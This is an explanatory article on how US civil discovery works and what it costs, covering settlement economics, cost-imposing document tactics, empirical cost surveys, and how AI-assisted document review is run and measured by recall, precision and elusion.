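# AI-generated document volume and the stability of adversarial civil litigation

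## How civil discovery works and who pays for it

In civil litigation, courts decide disputes between people, companies and public bodies over matters such as contracts, injuries, property and employment. A civil court may order one side to pay money, or to do or stop doing something, but it does not punish crimes. In the United States, much of the work comes before any trial, in a stage called discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and information that the other asks for. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force since 1938 and last amended in 2025, govern discovery in the federal courts. Their purpose, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, is "the just, speedy, and inexpensive determination of every action and proceeding."

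American litigation is adversarial. The parties choose their claims and gather and present the evidence, and a neutral judge or jury decides between them based on what they present. The judge does not investigate the facts. The parties also conduct discovery largely on their own. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders* (1978) that discovery under the rules is expected to proceed without a judge unless one party asks for protection or for an order against the other. Lawyers usually run each side's case, but a federal statute with roots in 1789 gives people the right to conduct their own. A self-represented litigant signs the court papers that a lawyer would otherwise sign. Companies must appear through a lawyer.

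Civil discovery leaves much to the parties, so it depends on practical limits to how much they can afford to write, request and read. It is unclear whether the system would remain stable if AI made both drafting and review cheap.

### From complaint to trial

For example, a sales manager complains of sex discrimination, and her company dismisses her two months later. She believes it dismissed her because she complained. Federal law forbids that kind of retaliation, and she may sue in federal court after first filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

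She starts her suit by filing a complaint. Rule 8, in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, requires only "a short and plain statement of the claim". The company has 21 days to answer by admitting or denying each allegation, or it can first move to dismiss, arguing that she would have no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge decides that motion on the complaint, before anyone has produced evidence. Specific facts count in her favour (the date she complained to the company, the date she was fired, what her supervisor said in between), but the bare assertion that the company retaliated does not.

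The motion to dismiss affects cost because it comes before most of the spending. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who has only conclusions cannot "unlock the doors of discovery" (quoted in Redish and McNamara, 2012). Filing the motion does not automatically stop discovery, but a company can ask the judge to pause it.

If her complaint survives, the two sides must confer, draw up a discovery plan and report it to the court. Each may then send the other written questions (interrogatories), question witnesses under oath (depositions) and demand documents. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* limits a party to 25 interrogatories per opponent unless the court or the opponent allows more, but Rule 34 sets no limit on the number of document requests.

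After discovery, or sometimes before it ends, either side may move for summary judgment, a decision without trial. In the University of Iowa's *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*, Rule 56 allows it when there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law favours the side that asks. Each party has to cite specific evidence, and the judge need consider only what they cite. The company here might cite two years of poor sales figures, and she might cite one email in which her supervisor calls her a troublemaker. If a reasonable jury could believe either account, the case goes to trial unless the parties settle.

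### One request for documents

She almost certainly does not have that email, because evidence of why a company dismissed someone sits mostly in the company's own files. A standard list of what each side hands over in cases like hers shows the imbalance. The Federal Judicial Center's *Pilot Project Regarding Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action* (2011) offered the list, written by a committee of lawyers from both sides of employment practice, for judges to use if they wished. The employee hands over documents such as her résumé, her diary entries about the events and records of her search for a new job. The company hands over her personnel file and evaluations, the documents it relied on in deciding to dismiss her, the relevant workplace policies, and communications about the facts among her managers and human resources staff. Unless the list specifies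 otherwise, the period covered begins three years before the dismissal, and each side has 30 days from the company's first formal response to the suit to hand over its documents.

Some judges adopted the list case by case, as Litkovitz (2013) did in *Compton v. Donley*, and the federal court for Northern California made it permanent in its *General Order No. 71* (2020). The list replaces only the opening exchange, and either side may still ask for more under the ordinary rules.

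Suppose she asks for all messages about her performance, complaint or dismissal that her supervisor, two executives and the human resources department sent or received over three years. She is the requesting party and the company is the producing party. Rule 34 requires her to describe what she wants "with reasonable particularity". The request can cover electronically stored information, which means data in any medium, such as email, chat messages, spreadsheets, databases and recordings. The company must respond in writing within 30 days. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and state whether it is withholding anything as a result. A common objection is that the request fails the proportionality test, which requires discovery to be worth its burden given the needs of the case.

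The company should have started work well before the request arrived, because a party must preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Its lawyers send the relevant staff a notice not to delete anything, and its technicians switch off automatic deletion. If messages are lost because the company did not take reasonable steps to keep them, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, and may impose harsher penalties if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the messages.

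Next the company has technicians copy the mailboxes, chat accounts and shared folders of the people concerned, and perhaps their phones. It may leave out sources that are not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost, such as old backup tapes. But it must identify those sources, and she can ask the judge to order a search of them anyway.

The company has collected far too much to read, so it narrows the material by date, removes duplicates and runs search terms, or uses software that learns from examples coded by lawyers (technology-assisted review). In the traditional method, lawyers then read each remaining message to decide whether it is responsive, meaning that it falls within what she properly asked for, regardless of which side it helps. If 20,000 messages remain, reading them at 50 an hour takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, for a single request in a modest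 case.

Some of the responsive messages will be privileged. The attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. Reviewers have to be more careful with these messages because a mistake gives the company's legal advice to its opponent. The Rules reduce this risk by letting a party that accidentally produces a privileged document notify the other side, which must then return, sequester or destroy it and may not use it until the claim is resolved.

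The remaining documents go to the employee's lawyers. Rule 34 lets the company produce them either as it keeps them in the ordinary course of business or organised and labelled to match the categories of the request. The second is much easier for the recipient.

When the company withholds documents as privileged, it must describe each one, or each kind, well enough for the other side to judge the claim, but without revealing the contents. It usually does this in a privilege log, which lists details such as the date, author, recipients and subject of each withheld item. Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) points out that the Rules do not require a log, although most parties use one. Logs can run to thousands of entries, and parties tend to deliver them late. Since December 1, 2025, the parties have had to discuss at the outset how and when they will make these claims.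 Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* reports that the rulemakers warn in their notes of "serious problems" when a log arrives on the eve of the discovery deadline, and suggest delivering documents and logs in instalments.

Suppose she gets 900 messages, but none from the week of her dismissal. Her lawyer must first try in good faith to resolve the dispute with the company's lawyer. If that fails, she can file a motion to compel, which asks the court to order the company to produce the missing messages. This is the first time a judge looks at her request. In many districts the motion goes to a magistrate judge, whom the court's district judges appoint for a fixed term and assign much of the pretrial work. The court treats an evasive or incomplete response as a failure to respond. The loser of the motion normally pays the winner's expenses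 for it, including lawyers' fees, unless the losing position was substantially justified or payment would be unjust.

### Who bears the cost

The producing party pays by default for everything from preservation to the privilege log, and the requesting party pays to read what it receives. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the producing party as its adversary's agent, required to search its own files at its own expense for the evidence most likely to hurt it.

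A judge can override the presumption that the producing party pays. To protect that party from "undue burden or expense", the judge may make discovery conditional on the requesting party's paying for it. The U.S. Supreme Court stated both the rule and the exception in *Oppenheimer*. In that case, investors who wanted to sue a mutual fund on behalf of a large class needed the names of the class members. Compiling them meant sorting paper records by hand and punching up to 300,000 computer cards, which would cost more than $16,000. The trial judge charged the fund, partly because the sum was modest beside its assets of more than $500 million. The Supreme Court held that the investors should pay, because an outside firm would charge the same price whoever hired it, only the investors would benefit from the list, and a party's wealth is normally the wrong measure of whether an expense is substantial.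 However, the Court treated the list as part of notifying the class, so its decision did not change the presumption for ordinary discovery.

Lawyers' fees follow a separate principle, the American rule, under which each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Justice Alito wrote for the Supreme Court in 2021 that federal litigation is often expensive and that each party generally bears many of its own expenses. The winner can normally recover "costs" under Rule 54, but these are smaller items such as court fees and transcripts.

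Employment cases are a partial exception. Several civil rights statutes let a court make the loser pay the fees of a "prevailing party", and Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, reminds its clients in *SCOTUS Makes It Harder for Plaintiffs to Recover Attorneys’ Fees* that they can face such awards. These provisions mostly help employees, since a winning employer can usually recover fees only if the claim was frivolous. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff prevails only when a court conclusively resolves the claim and grants lasting relief. An employee who accepts a private settlement therefore has no automatic right to fees and has to negotiate them in the settlement.

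### Why discovery costs shape settlements

Hardly any of these cases reach trial. According to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*, federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4 percent, reached trial. Excluding the 162,125 personal injury suits between citizens of different states, which lower the rate, the share was still only about 0.6 percent. Among employment discrimination cases under federal law, 98 of 10,185 reached trial. The overall share has been falling for decades, from 4.3 percent in 1990 to 1.1 percent in 2015, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. These counts do not separate settlements from dismissals and summary judgments, so they cannot be used to work out how many employees received money.

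The price at which a case settles depends partly on the merits and partly on what each side would have to spend if it went on. Suppose the manager has a 40 percent chance of winning $200,000 at trial, so her claim is worth $80,000 on average, and that going on would cost her another $20,000 and the company another $60,000. She should accept anything above $60,000, which is her average winnings less her costs. The company should pay anything below $140,000, which is its average loss plus its costs. If they split the difference, they settle at $100,000. If the costs were reversed, so that she faced $60,000 and the company $20,000, the range would run from $20,000 to $100,000. The midpoint would fall by $40,000 to $60,000, even though the merits of her claim had not changed.

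The model is crude because it assumes that both sides agree on the odds and bargain equally well. It also leaves out the fee statutes, which would raise both ends of the range because the company would expect to pay part of her lawyers' bill. But its main result is that, other things being equal, the side with the higher costs settles on worse terms, which Curl and colleagues call a core premise of litigation economics. Only future costs affect the settlement, because money already spent is gone whether or not the parties settle. The pressure to settle because of discovery is therefore greatest just before discovery begins.

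Curl and colleagues estimate that discovery accounts for roughly a third to a half of all litigation costs in cases that use it, though they caution that the empirical evidence is thin. In the example, most of the burden falls on the company because it holds the files. A plaintiff with few documents and a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings can therefore have a bargaining advantage regardless of the strength of the claim. The party with the files can have the advantage instead if it has the money to keep going and the plaintiff is paying by the hour.

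### Other ways to run a lawsuit

Parties in other legal systems face much less of this. England also has an adversarial system, but its usual duty of disclosure is narrower. A party makes a reasonable search for the documents it relies on and those that help or harm either side's case, and a wider search generally needs the court's approval. The loser also generally pays a large part of the winner's legal costs, so a party that runs up costs may end up paying them. SCOTUSblog contrasts this practice with the American rule. In civil-law countries such as Germany, the judge does much of the fact-finding. The parties attach the documents they rely on, and the judge identifies the disputed facts that matter, questions the witnesses and may order a party to produce a particular document that one of them has referred to. The parties have no general right to search each other's files, so they have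 little opportunity to overwhelm each other with documents. In employment claims, English employment tribunals and German labour courts of first instance normally depart from the loser-pays rule and leave each side to pay its own lawyer.

In systems with narrower discovery, some evidence never comes out. German employment law partly compensates by putting the burden of justifying many dismissals on the employer, who must then produce the documents itself. American law more often requires the employee to prove the employer's motive, and gives her the right to search the company's email for evidence of it.

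## How documents are used to impose costs on an opponent

The sales manager's lawyer might need an hour to write a request that takes her former employer ten weeks of reading to answer. That gap gives a party a reason to create work for its opponent even when the documents won't help its own case. Document warfare means using the volume of requests, productions or filings to raise an opponent's costs or hide what matters, regardless of the merits. Lawyers and judges more often complain of "discovery abuse", a looser term that covers some conduct unrelated to volume, such as coaching a witness, and leaves out the motions and briefs that parties file with the court.

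### What counts as document warfare

Over-requesting most directly exploits the gap between the cost of requesting documents and the cost of producing them. By changing a few words, a lawyer can turn a request for messages about one dismissal into a request for messages about all dismissals. Practitioners told Cooter and Rubinfeld (*An Economic Model of Legal Discovery*, 1994) that abuse usually takes the form of excessive written questions and document production, and less often of depositions.

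A producing party can hand over so many documents that the important email is hard to find among hundreds of thousands of others. Curl and colleagues repeat an extreme story from the legal scholar Charles Yablon, in which one side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that the opposing lawyers could hardly read them and felt sick trying. Courts have a rule against disorganised productions, but a neatly organised production can still be far too large.

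Motions impose costs because the other side has to answer them or risk losing the point. Gilson and Mnookin, in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), described commercial cases in which motion met counter-motion, each with its own demand for sanctions, until the merits became secondary. One federal judge in Washington, D.C., lost patience with these pretrial fights and titled a ruling "Order on One Millionth Discovery Dispute" (Overlawyered, 2015). A single long filing can have a similar effect. Many courts require a party seeking summary judgment to list the undisputed facts in numbered paragraphs, and the judge may treat any paragraph the opponent fails to answer as admitted. Filing three hundred paragraphs costs little more than filing thirty, but the opponent has to look up evidence for each one.

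A party can use documents to impose costs on its opponent whether or not its case is good. A frivolous claim, which has no basis in law or fact, can be only three pages long. A company with an excellent defence can still overwhelm its opponent with documents, and a plaintiff who deserves to win can still send 400 requests in the hope of a quick settlement.

Thorough discovery can generate just as much paper as discovery meant to impose costs, so the difference has to lie in what the party gains from it. In 1989 John Setear, then a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, separated "informational benefits", which come from what an answer contains, from "impositional benefits", which come from the cost of answering. *How We Got Here* (Elliott 2018) treats this distinction as one of the main insights in the literature on discovery costs. The distinction also suggests a test, which is whether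 a party would take the same step if its opponent could answer or read everything at no cost. A party that wants information still would, but a party that wants leverage would no longer have a reason to.

Suppose the sales manager's lawyer asks for every message that four departments sent over three years, and the company delivers 600,000. Her lawyer cannot read them all and accuses the company of a document dump. If the company searched honestly and sent what she asked for, this is not document warfare, because it would have sent the same set to an opponent who could read everything. It looks more like document warfare if the company refused an offer to narrow the request, or padded the set with newsletters and automatic notices that nobody could think responsive.

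Broad requests are harder to judge, because a person who has never seen the files cannot know what to ask for. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) points out that a party with something to hide will want an honest request to look like a fishing expedition, and concludes that judges should generally treat what parties say about each other's requests as unreliable. Mixed motives are harder still, because a lawyer may want the emails and also be pleased that finding them will be expensive for the other side. If the lawyer would have sent the same request even without that expense, it falls outside the definition, although it may still cost more than it is worth.

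Some parties generate large volumes of documents without meaning to burden their opponents. Companies keep enormous mailboxes, lawyers copy old requests into new cases, and a self-represented litigant may file all sixty pages that a chatbot wrote. The opponent's bill and the judge's reading load are the same as if the burden were deliberate, but a rule that punishes bad motives will not cover these cases.

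### The party that triggers the work does not pay for it

Frank Easterbrook, a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago, gave the best-known account of the problem in *Discovery as Abuse* (1989), a short comment on Setear's article that Elliott quotes at length. He argued that impositional discovery depends on unequal costs, because a requester who spends little while the opponent spends a lot can use the difference to bargain. He thought judges could do almost nothing about it while the parties controlled the claims and the discovery. "We cannot prevent what we cannot detect," he wrote (quoted in Gilson and Mnookin). In his view, a magistrate judge cannot tell a useful request from a punitive one without knowing what is in the files or how the requester plans to prove the case.

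The legal scholar Robert Bone compares excessive discovery to a factory that pollutes too much because other people bear part of the cost. Cooter and Rubinfeld express the same idea in algebra. Let *v* be the amount by which a request raises the expected value of the requester's claim, *r* the requester's cost of making it, and *c* the opponent's cost of complying. The request is worth its total cost only if *v* is greater than *r* + *c*, but the requester pays only *r* and so keeps asking as long as *v* is greater than *r*. A requester will therefore send a request that costs $500 to write and $40,000 to answer, even if it adds only $3,000 to the value of the claim.

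Cooter and Rubinfeld call such a request misuse, or abuse if the requester knows the figures. They also distinguish "informational abuse", in which the requester wants the facts but not enough to justify the cost, from "impositional abuse", in which the purpose is to impose costs on the opponent. Only impositional abuse is document warfare. Wasteful discovery can therefore be common even if few lawyers set out to hurt anyone, which matters when interpreting the evidence on costs.

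Like Easterbrook, Cooter and Rubinfeld proposed making the requester pay, which removes the need for a judge to guess at motives. In their preferred version, the producing party pays up to a set amount and the requester pays the reasonable cost beyond it. Suppose the plaintiff's requests cost the defendant $2,000 and the defendant's requests cost the plaintiff $1,000. With the threshold at $1,500, the plaintiff reimburses $500, so each side pays $1,500, and the plaintiff pays the reasonable cost of any further requests it makes. They wanted courts to set the threshold from past cases of the same kind, so that parties could not shift it by their own spending.

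If the requesting party pays, a producing party could inflate its costs to deter requests, though Elliott thinks judges are good at spotting this because they review lawyers' bills whenever they award fees. The more serious objection is fairness. When the sales manager asks for the emails, nobody yet knows whether the company broke the law, and if it did, the rule would charge her for proving it. Easterbrook replied that people of modest means rarely take part in cases with voluminous discovery, and that courts could exempt them. Elliott prefers to allocate the costs afterwards, for example by charging them to a party that turned down a settlement offer and then won less than that at trial.

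### What the threat is worth in a settlement

If a claim has an expected judgment of $100,000, and continuing to litigate would cost the plaintiff $5,000 and the defendant $300,000, mostly to search and review its files, the plaintiff can expect to net $95,000 by continuing and the defendant to lose $400,000. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both sides. The midpoint is $247,500, which exceeds the expected judgment by $147,500 because of the difference in litigation costs, not the merits.

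If AI review cuts the defendant's cost to $30,000, the range shrinks to between $95,000 and $130,000, and the midpoint falls to $112,500. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, expected earlier review software to have a similar effect, lowering discovery costs and narrowing the gap between the two sides' costs. This would weaken the case for rules designed to protect defendants from expensive discovery. However, the defendant's cost may not stay at $30,000 if the plaintiff responds by asking for ten times as much.

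The effect is largest for weak claims. If the expected judgment were only $5,000, the plaintiff would gain nothing on average by continuing the case, yet at the old costs the defendant would be better off settling for anything up to $305,000. At the new costs, that limit is $35,000.

A defendant can use the same arithmetic. Suppose that in the original case it could spend another $20,000 to produce a million marginal pages, which the plaintiff would have to spend $80,000 to read. The settlement range would run from $15,000 to $420,000. The midpoint would drop by $30,000, so the defendant would gain from the threat even though carrying it out would cost money.

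In Cooter and Rubinfeld's model, each extra dollar of discovery cost for the defendant adds 50 cents to the settlement. They say in a note that this holds however the parties divide bargaining power, but under their own formula for unequal bargaining, a plaintiff who can capture 80 percent of the gains from settling would collect an extra 80 cents.

These numbers matter only if the defendant believes the threat. A plaintiff who has no use for the documents loses $5,000 by carrying it out. Cooter and Rubinfeld therefore say that the plaintiff must either be able to commit to excessive discovery or face similar opponents often enough to value a reputation for toughness. A law firm that brings the same kind of case every month fits the second condition better than its clients do.

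Ordinary features of litigation also make the threat believable. Most requests have some chance of turning up something useful, so a plaintiff can rationally follow through, and the defendant cannot count on a judge to intervene. A lawyer paid by the hour loses nothing by continuing. The order of events also matters. According to the Manhattan Institute, Easterbrook contrasted American procedure with that of continental courts at the conference for which he wrote his comment. Continental courts, he noted, can refuse to look into a second issue until the plaintiff has proved the first. In the United States, nearly all discovery comes before the trial on any issue, so the defendant faces the cost of discovery on all the issues at once.

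The threat of retaliation is the main check on using discovery to impose costs. Setear compared discovery to nuclear deterrence, and two companies with equally large archives may each hold back because the other can respond in kind. An individual with a diary and a few dozen emails has little for a company to search, so the company can burden her more by over-producing documents and filing motions.

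Nobody knows how much settlement money reflects avoided costs, as Elliott concedes, but he cites two estimates. A General Electric lawyer, speaking as an interested party, told a 2012 conference that avoiding discovery costs drove 90 percent of the company's settlement decisions. David Sherwyn, Samuel Estreicher and Michael Heise estimated in a 2005 article that an employer would spend at least $75,000 to take a discrimination case as far as summary judgment, so paying $4,000 to end one almost always made business sense. Outside class actions, judges rarely learn what discovery cost or what the parties settled for.

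### Why lawyers escalate, and when they do not

In the settlement model, one side threatens the other. Gilson and Mnookin asked why both sides fight over documents when both would be richer if neither did. Their model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated.

Two people dispute how to divide $100. Each holds some information that helps the other side, and each must choose whether to disclose or hide it without knowing the other's choice. If both disclose, a judge gives each of them $50. If both hide, each spends $15 to extract part of what the other is hiding and ends up with $35. If only one hides, that player gets $70, and the other gets an award of $30, spends $15 on extraction and keeps $15. Each player does better by hiding, whether the other discloses ($70 against $50) or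 hides ($35 against $15), so both hide and each ends up $15 worse off than if both had disclosed.

A lawsuit contains many such encounters, but Gilson and Mnookin doubted that repetition would build trust between the parties. Each side can roughly predict when the case will end and has no reason to cooperate in the last round. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Litigants also misread each other, because a slow production may result from obstruction or a broken server. A contract to "disclose all material information" would not help much, since each side may know that the other broke it but be unable to prove it to a judge.

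They argued that clients could escape this problem through their choice of lawyers. Opposing lawyers will meet in court again even if their clients never do. A lawyer known for cooperating has a reputation to lose by cheating, so hiring one makes a client's promise to cooperate believable. If the opponent hires an aggressive lawyer instead, the client can switch lawyers early at little cost. The opposing lawyer can police cheating without proof that would satisfy a judge, and needs only enough experience to recognise bad conduct and colleagues to tell about it.

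Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants chose a "lawyer" to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them: one type always cooperated, one never did, and one played a mixture that the participant set in advance. Two cooperative lawyers earned their clients $5 each, and two uncooperative ones earned them $3 each. When the two types met, the cooperative lawyer's client earned $1 and the other client earned $7. In one version the choice was final, while in the other, participants who had chosen a cooperative lawyer and faced an uncooperative one could switch. Participants chose cooperative lawyers significantly more often when they could switch. The experiment supports the logic of commitment, but these lawyers were fixed strategies that could not act against their reputations or overbill their clients.

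Gilson and Mnookin worried that opposing lawyers might quietly prolong a dispute because both earn fees from it, and that a large client might press a cooperative lawyer to defect. Law firms have more reputation to protect than individual lawyers do, but many reward their lawyers for the hours they bill. Reputations also weaken as the legal community grows, because lawyers are less likely to know their opponents or face them again. The annual number of contract cases in federal courts rose from about 14,000 in the 1960s to more than 47,000 by 1986. The model also assumes that everybody has a lawyer, but a self-represented litigant with one lawsuit has no professional reputation to lose.

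### Costs before generative AI

Very large document productions are fairly recent. The first commercial Xerox copier went on sale in 1959, and until 1970 a party needed the court's permission, and a good reason, to obtain documents under Rule 34. Elliott recalls Judge Gerhard Gesell telling him that in the days of photostats, lawyers typically sent out four or five documents for copying, even in a complex antitrust case.

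The best evidence on ordinary cases comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. In May and June 2009 it surveyed lawyers in recently closed civil cases, excluding types of case that rarely involve discovery, and nearly half responded. *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) reported that in cases with some discovery, median total costs, including lawyers' fees, were $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. At the 95th percentile they were $280,000 and $300,000. In the median case, discovery accounted for 20 percent of the plaintiff's costs and 27 percent of the defendant's. Both shares were lower than the lawyers thought proper for a typical federal case, where their median answers were 33 percent on the plaintiffs' side and 40 percent on the defendants'.

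Lee and Willging sampled cases and asked about each one. IAALS's *Preserving Access and Identifying Excess* (2010) compares several other surveys presented to the same 2010 conference on civil litigation at Duke Law School. Those surveys went to members of lawyers' organisations such as the American College of Trial Lawyers, so they measure the opinions of lawyers, who may remember the worst cases best.

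For *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Corporation collected cost records for 57 large electronic productions from eight very large companies that agreed to take part, so their sample cannot show how often such productions happen. The median production cost about $1.8 million. Of each dollar spent, about 73 cents went to review by lawyers, 19 cents to processing the data and 8 cents to collecting it.

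If the defendant's $300,000 in the settlement example were split in the same proportions, free review would still leave $81,000 for collection and processing, and the top of the settlement range would be $181,000. It would fall to $130,000 only if collection and processing costs also fell.

The most alarming figures come from the *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), which Lawyers for Civil Justice submitted to the Duke conference with the Civil Justice Reform Group and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute. All three groups represent the interests of business defendants. The survey was of Fortune 200 companies, the largest in America by revenue, and includes only those that chose to respond. Curl and colleagues cite its main finding that, in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, average litigation costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115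 million in 2008, an increase of 74 percent before adjusting for inflation. Because this is an average per company, the increase could reflect more expensive lawsuits, more lawsuits, or both.

The survey also found that in major cases that went to trial in 2008, companies produced an average of 4,980,441 pages and the parties marked 4,772 pages as exhibits, or roughly one in a thousand. This often-cited ratio exaggerates the waste, because a document can guide a deposition, change a settlement offer or rule out a theory without becoming an exhibit.

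These studies conflict less than they seem to, because litigation costs are extremely uneven. If 95 of 100 cases cost the defendant $20,000 each and the other five cost $2 million each, the median is $20,000, but the five large cases account for 84 percent of the money. The system therefore appears to work cheaply in a survey of cases and to be out of control in a survey of big companies' budgets. The legal scholar Bryant Garth wrote in 1998 of "two very distinct worlds" of discovery, an inexpensive one for the overwhelming majority of cases and a contentious one for high-stakes ones. Easterbrook likewise associated impositional discovery with big cases between well-funded parties.

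All three studies measured the cost of discovery, but their data could not show how much of it came from parties trying to hurt their opponents, which Easterbrook thought no outsider could detect. In 2019 the Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute tried to update the typical-case figures by putting similar questions to a random sample of lawyers whose federal cases had closed in late 2018. Only 91 replied, and the institute warns in its *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) that this is too few to support any conclusion. The last good measurement of discovery costs in ordinary federal cases is therefore from 2009, well before lawyers had generative AI.

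## How machines review documents and how their accuracy is measured

In the large productions that RAND studied, most of the money went to lawyers reading documents, so a machine that read well enough would remove much of the cost of a broad request. But a company that leaves nearly a million documents unread needs a way to know, and to show its opponent, that the evidence isn't among them. The measurements lawyers use for this come from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search.

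### Four ways to find responsive documents

Keyword search was the first method. In the sales manager's case, the company's lawyers would draw up a list of terms, such as her name, "complaint" and "performance", and the software would return every message containing at least one of them. Junior reviewers would read those messages and mark each one responsive or not, and senior lawyers would re-read a share of their work, commonly 5 to 15 percent. Nobody would read the messages that the search didn't return. *When tools aren't enough* (Butler, 2026) points out that a search for "ice cream" misses a document that says "gelato". The company's search would likewise miss a supervisor's message that said "our troublemaker is at it again", because it contains none of the terms.

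Lawyers can badly overestimate how much their searches find. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested experienced legal practitioners who searched by keyword through a real document collection they knew well. The searchers believed they were finding at least 75 percent of the responsive documents but were finding about 20 percent. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe the experiment in an article on how to test modern reviews statistically, published in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*'s *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. The 20 percent figure comes from one old collection and may not hold elsewhere, but the experiment shows why a lawyer's confidence in a search is poor evidence that it worked.

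Technology-assisted review learns from examples instead of searching for a list of words. In the earliest commercial version, which practitioners call TAR 1.0, lawyers who know the case code a seed set of documents, usually a random sample plus some they already know are important. The software finds patterns of language that separate the responsive documents from the others and uses them to predict how the lawyers would code the rest. To test it, the lawyers also code a separate random sample, called the control set, and withhold those decisions from the software. If its predictions for the control set differ too often from the lawyers' decisions, they code more examples and test again. Once more examples stop improving the predictions, they freeze the model, score every document in the collection and pick a cutoff. Reviewers read only the documents that score above it. The method requires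 a lot of time at the start from the lawyers who understand the case best.

In continuous active learning, or TAR 2.0, reviewers start reading without a separate training stage. The software keeps retraining on their decisions and moves the unread documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. If several responsive messages call the sales manager "the Ohio problem", other messages with that phrase move up. The reviewers stop when the queue yields almost nothing responsive. This method needs less preparation from senior lawyers but depends heavily on the reviewers, because a wrong decision both excludes a document and trains the software on a mistake. Documents unlike anything the reviewers have marked responsive can also stay at the bottom of the ranking, so Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to sample there from time to time.

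Generative AI review works from written instructions instead of coded examples. A lawyer writes a prompt, much like a manual for human reviewers, that describes the dispute, the people involved and their other names, and what makes a document responsive. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, applies the prompt to a few dozen documents. Lawyers look at the documents where they disagree with the model, rewrite the unclear parts of the prompt and try again. They then run the prompt on a random sample of about 1,000 documents that someone other than the prompt's writer has coded. If the error rates are acceptable, the model reviews the whole collection one document at a time and returns a prediction for each, usually with a reason and supporting quotations. Lawyers can read the borderline documents themselves and check a sample of the others.

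Ahmadia and colleagues regard generative AI review as TAR 1.0 with a new underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California also treated it as a form of TAR. The model's answers can vary slightly between runs, although according to the article they vary less than those of human review teams. Lawyers may have to repeat the test if the vendor updates the model, they change the prompt, or many new documents arrive.

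Lawyers normally still decide which responsive documents to withhold as privileged, whichever method finds them. In the paper era, Butler notes, junior reviewers sorted for relevance while more experienced attorneys handled privilege. The consultancy EY describes a similar division now, in which AI flags potentially privileged messages for the review team. A message from the company's lawyer about lunch is not privileged, but a note between two managers that repeats the lawyer's advice may be. Privilege depends on who the lawyers are, why somebody wrote the message and who else received it, which the text alone may not show. Some lawyers use generative AI for privilege review, but the studies below measured how well it identifies responsive documents.

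### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose a company collects 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 are responsive. Its review returns 24,000 documents, and 16,000 of those are responsive.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 16,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Set aside | 4,000 | 972,000 | 976,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, here 16,000 out of 20,000, or 80 percent. Low recall deprives the requesting party of evidence. Precision is the share of returned documents that are responsive, here 16,000 out of 24,000, or 67 percent. The company's lawyers must check the other 8,000 unresponsive documents, and the other side may have to read them too. Elusion is the share of set-aside documents that are responsive, here 4,000 out of 976,000, or 0.41 percent.

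A lawyer for the company could truthfully tell the court that more than 99.5 percent of the documents it set aside were not responsive, even though the review missed a fifth of the responsive ones. Elusion measures the missed documents as a share of everything set aside, while recall depends on their share of the much smaller number of responsive documents. Only 2 percent of this collection was responsive, so a review that found nothing would have an elusion of just 2 percent. Ahmadia and colleagues call it a common error to read elusion as the inverse of recall, and give an example in which elusion is 5 percent and recall is 55 percent.

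In a real case nobody knows that there are 20,000 responsive documents, so the company has to estimate how many it missed. It can draw 2,000 of the set-aside documents at random and have a lawyer read them, which takes about 40 hours at 50 an hour. On average the lawyer would find eight responsive ones, or 0.4 percent, which implies about 3,900 missed documents in the pile and a recall of about 80 percent. With so small a count, chance could easily have produced five or twelve instead. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.79 percent, which corresponds to 1,700 to 7,700 missed documents and a recall of 68 to 90 percent. The eight documents can also show the lawyers where the review went wrong, for example if six of them came from one executive's chat account.

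Smaller samples can mislead. Under the "Rule of Three" given by Ahmadia and colleagues, if a sample contains no responsive documents, the true rate is probably no higher than three divided by the sample size. A sample of 300 set-aside documents from this collection would contain no responsive ones about 29 percent of the time. That result would show only that elusion is probably no higher than 1 percent, which allows for as many as 9,760 missed documents and a recall as low as 62 percent. A lawyer's report that a sample of set-aside documents contained no responsive ones therefore means little without the sample size.

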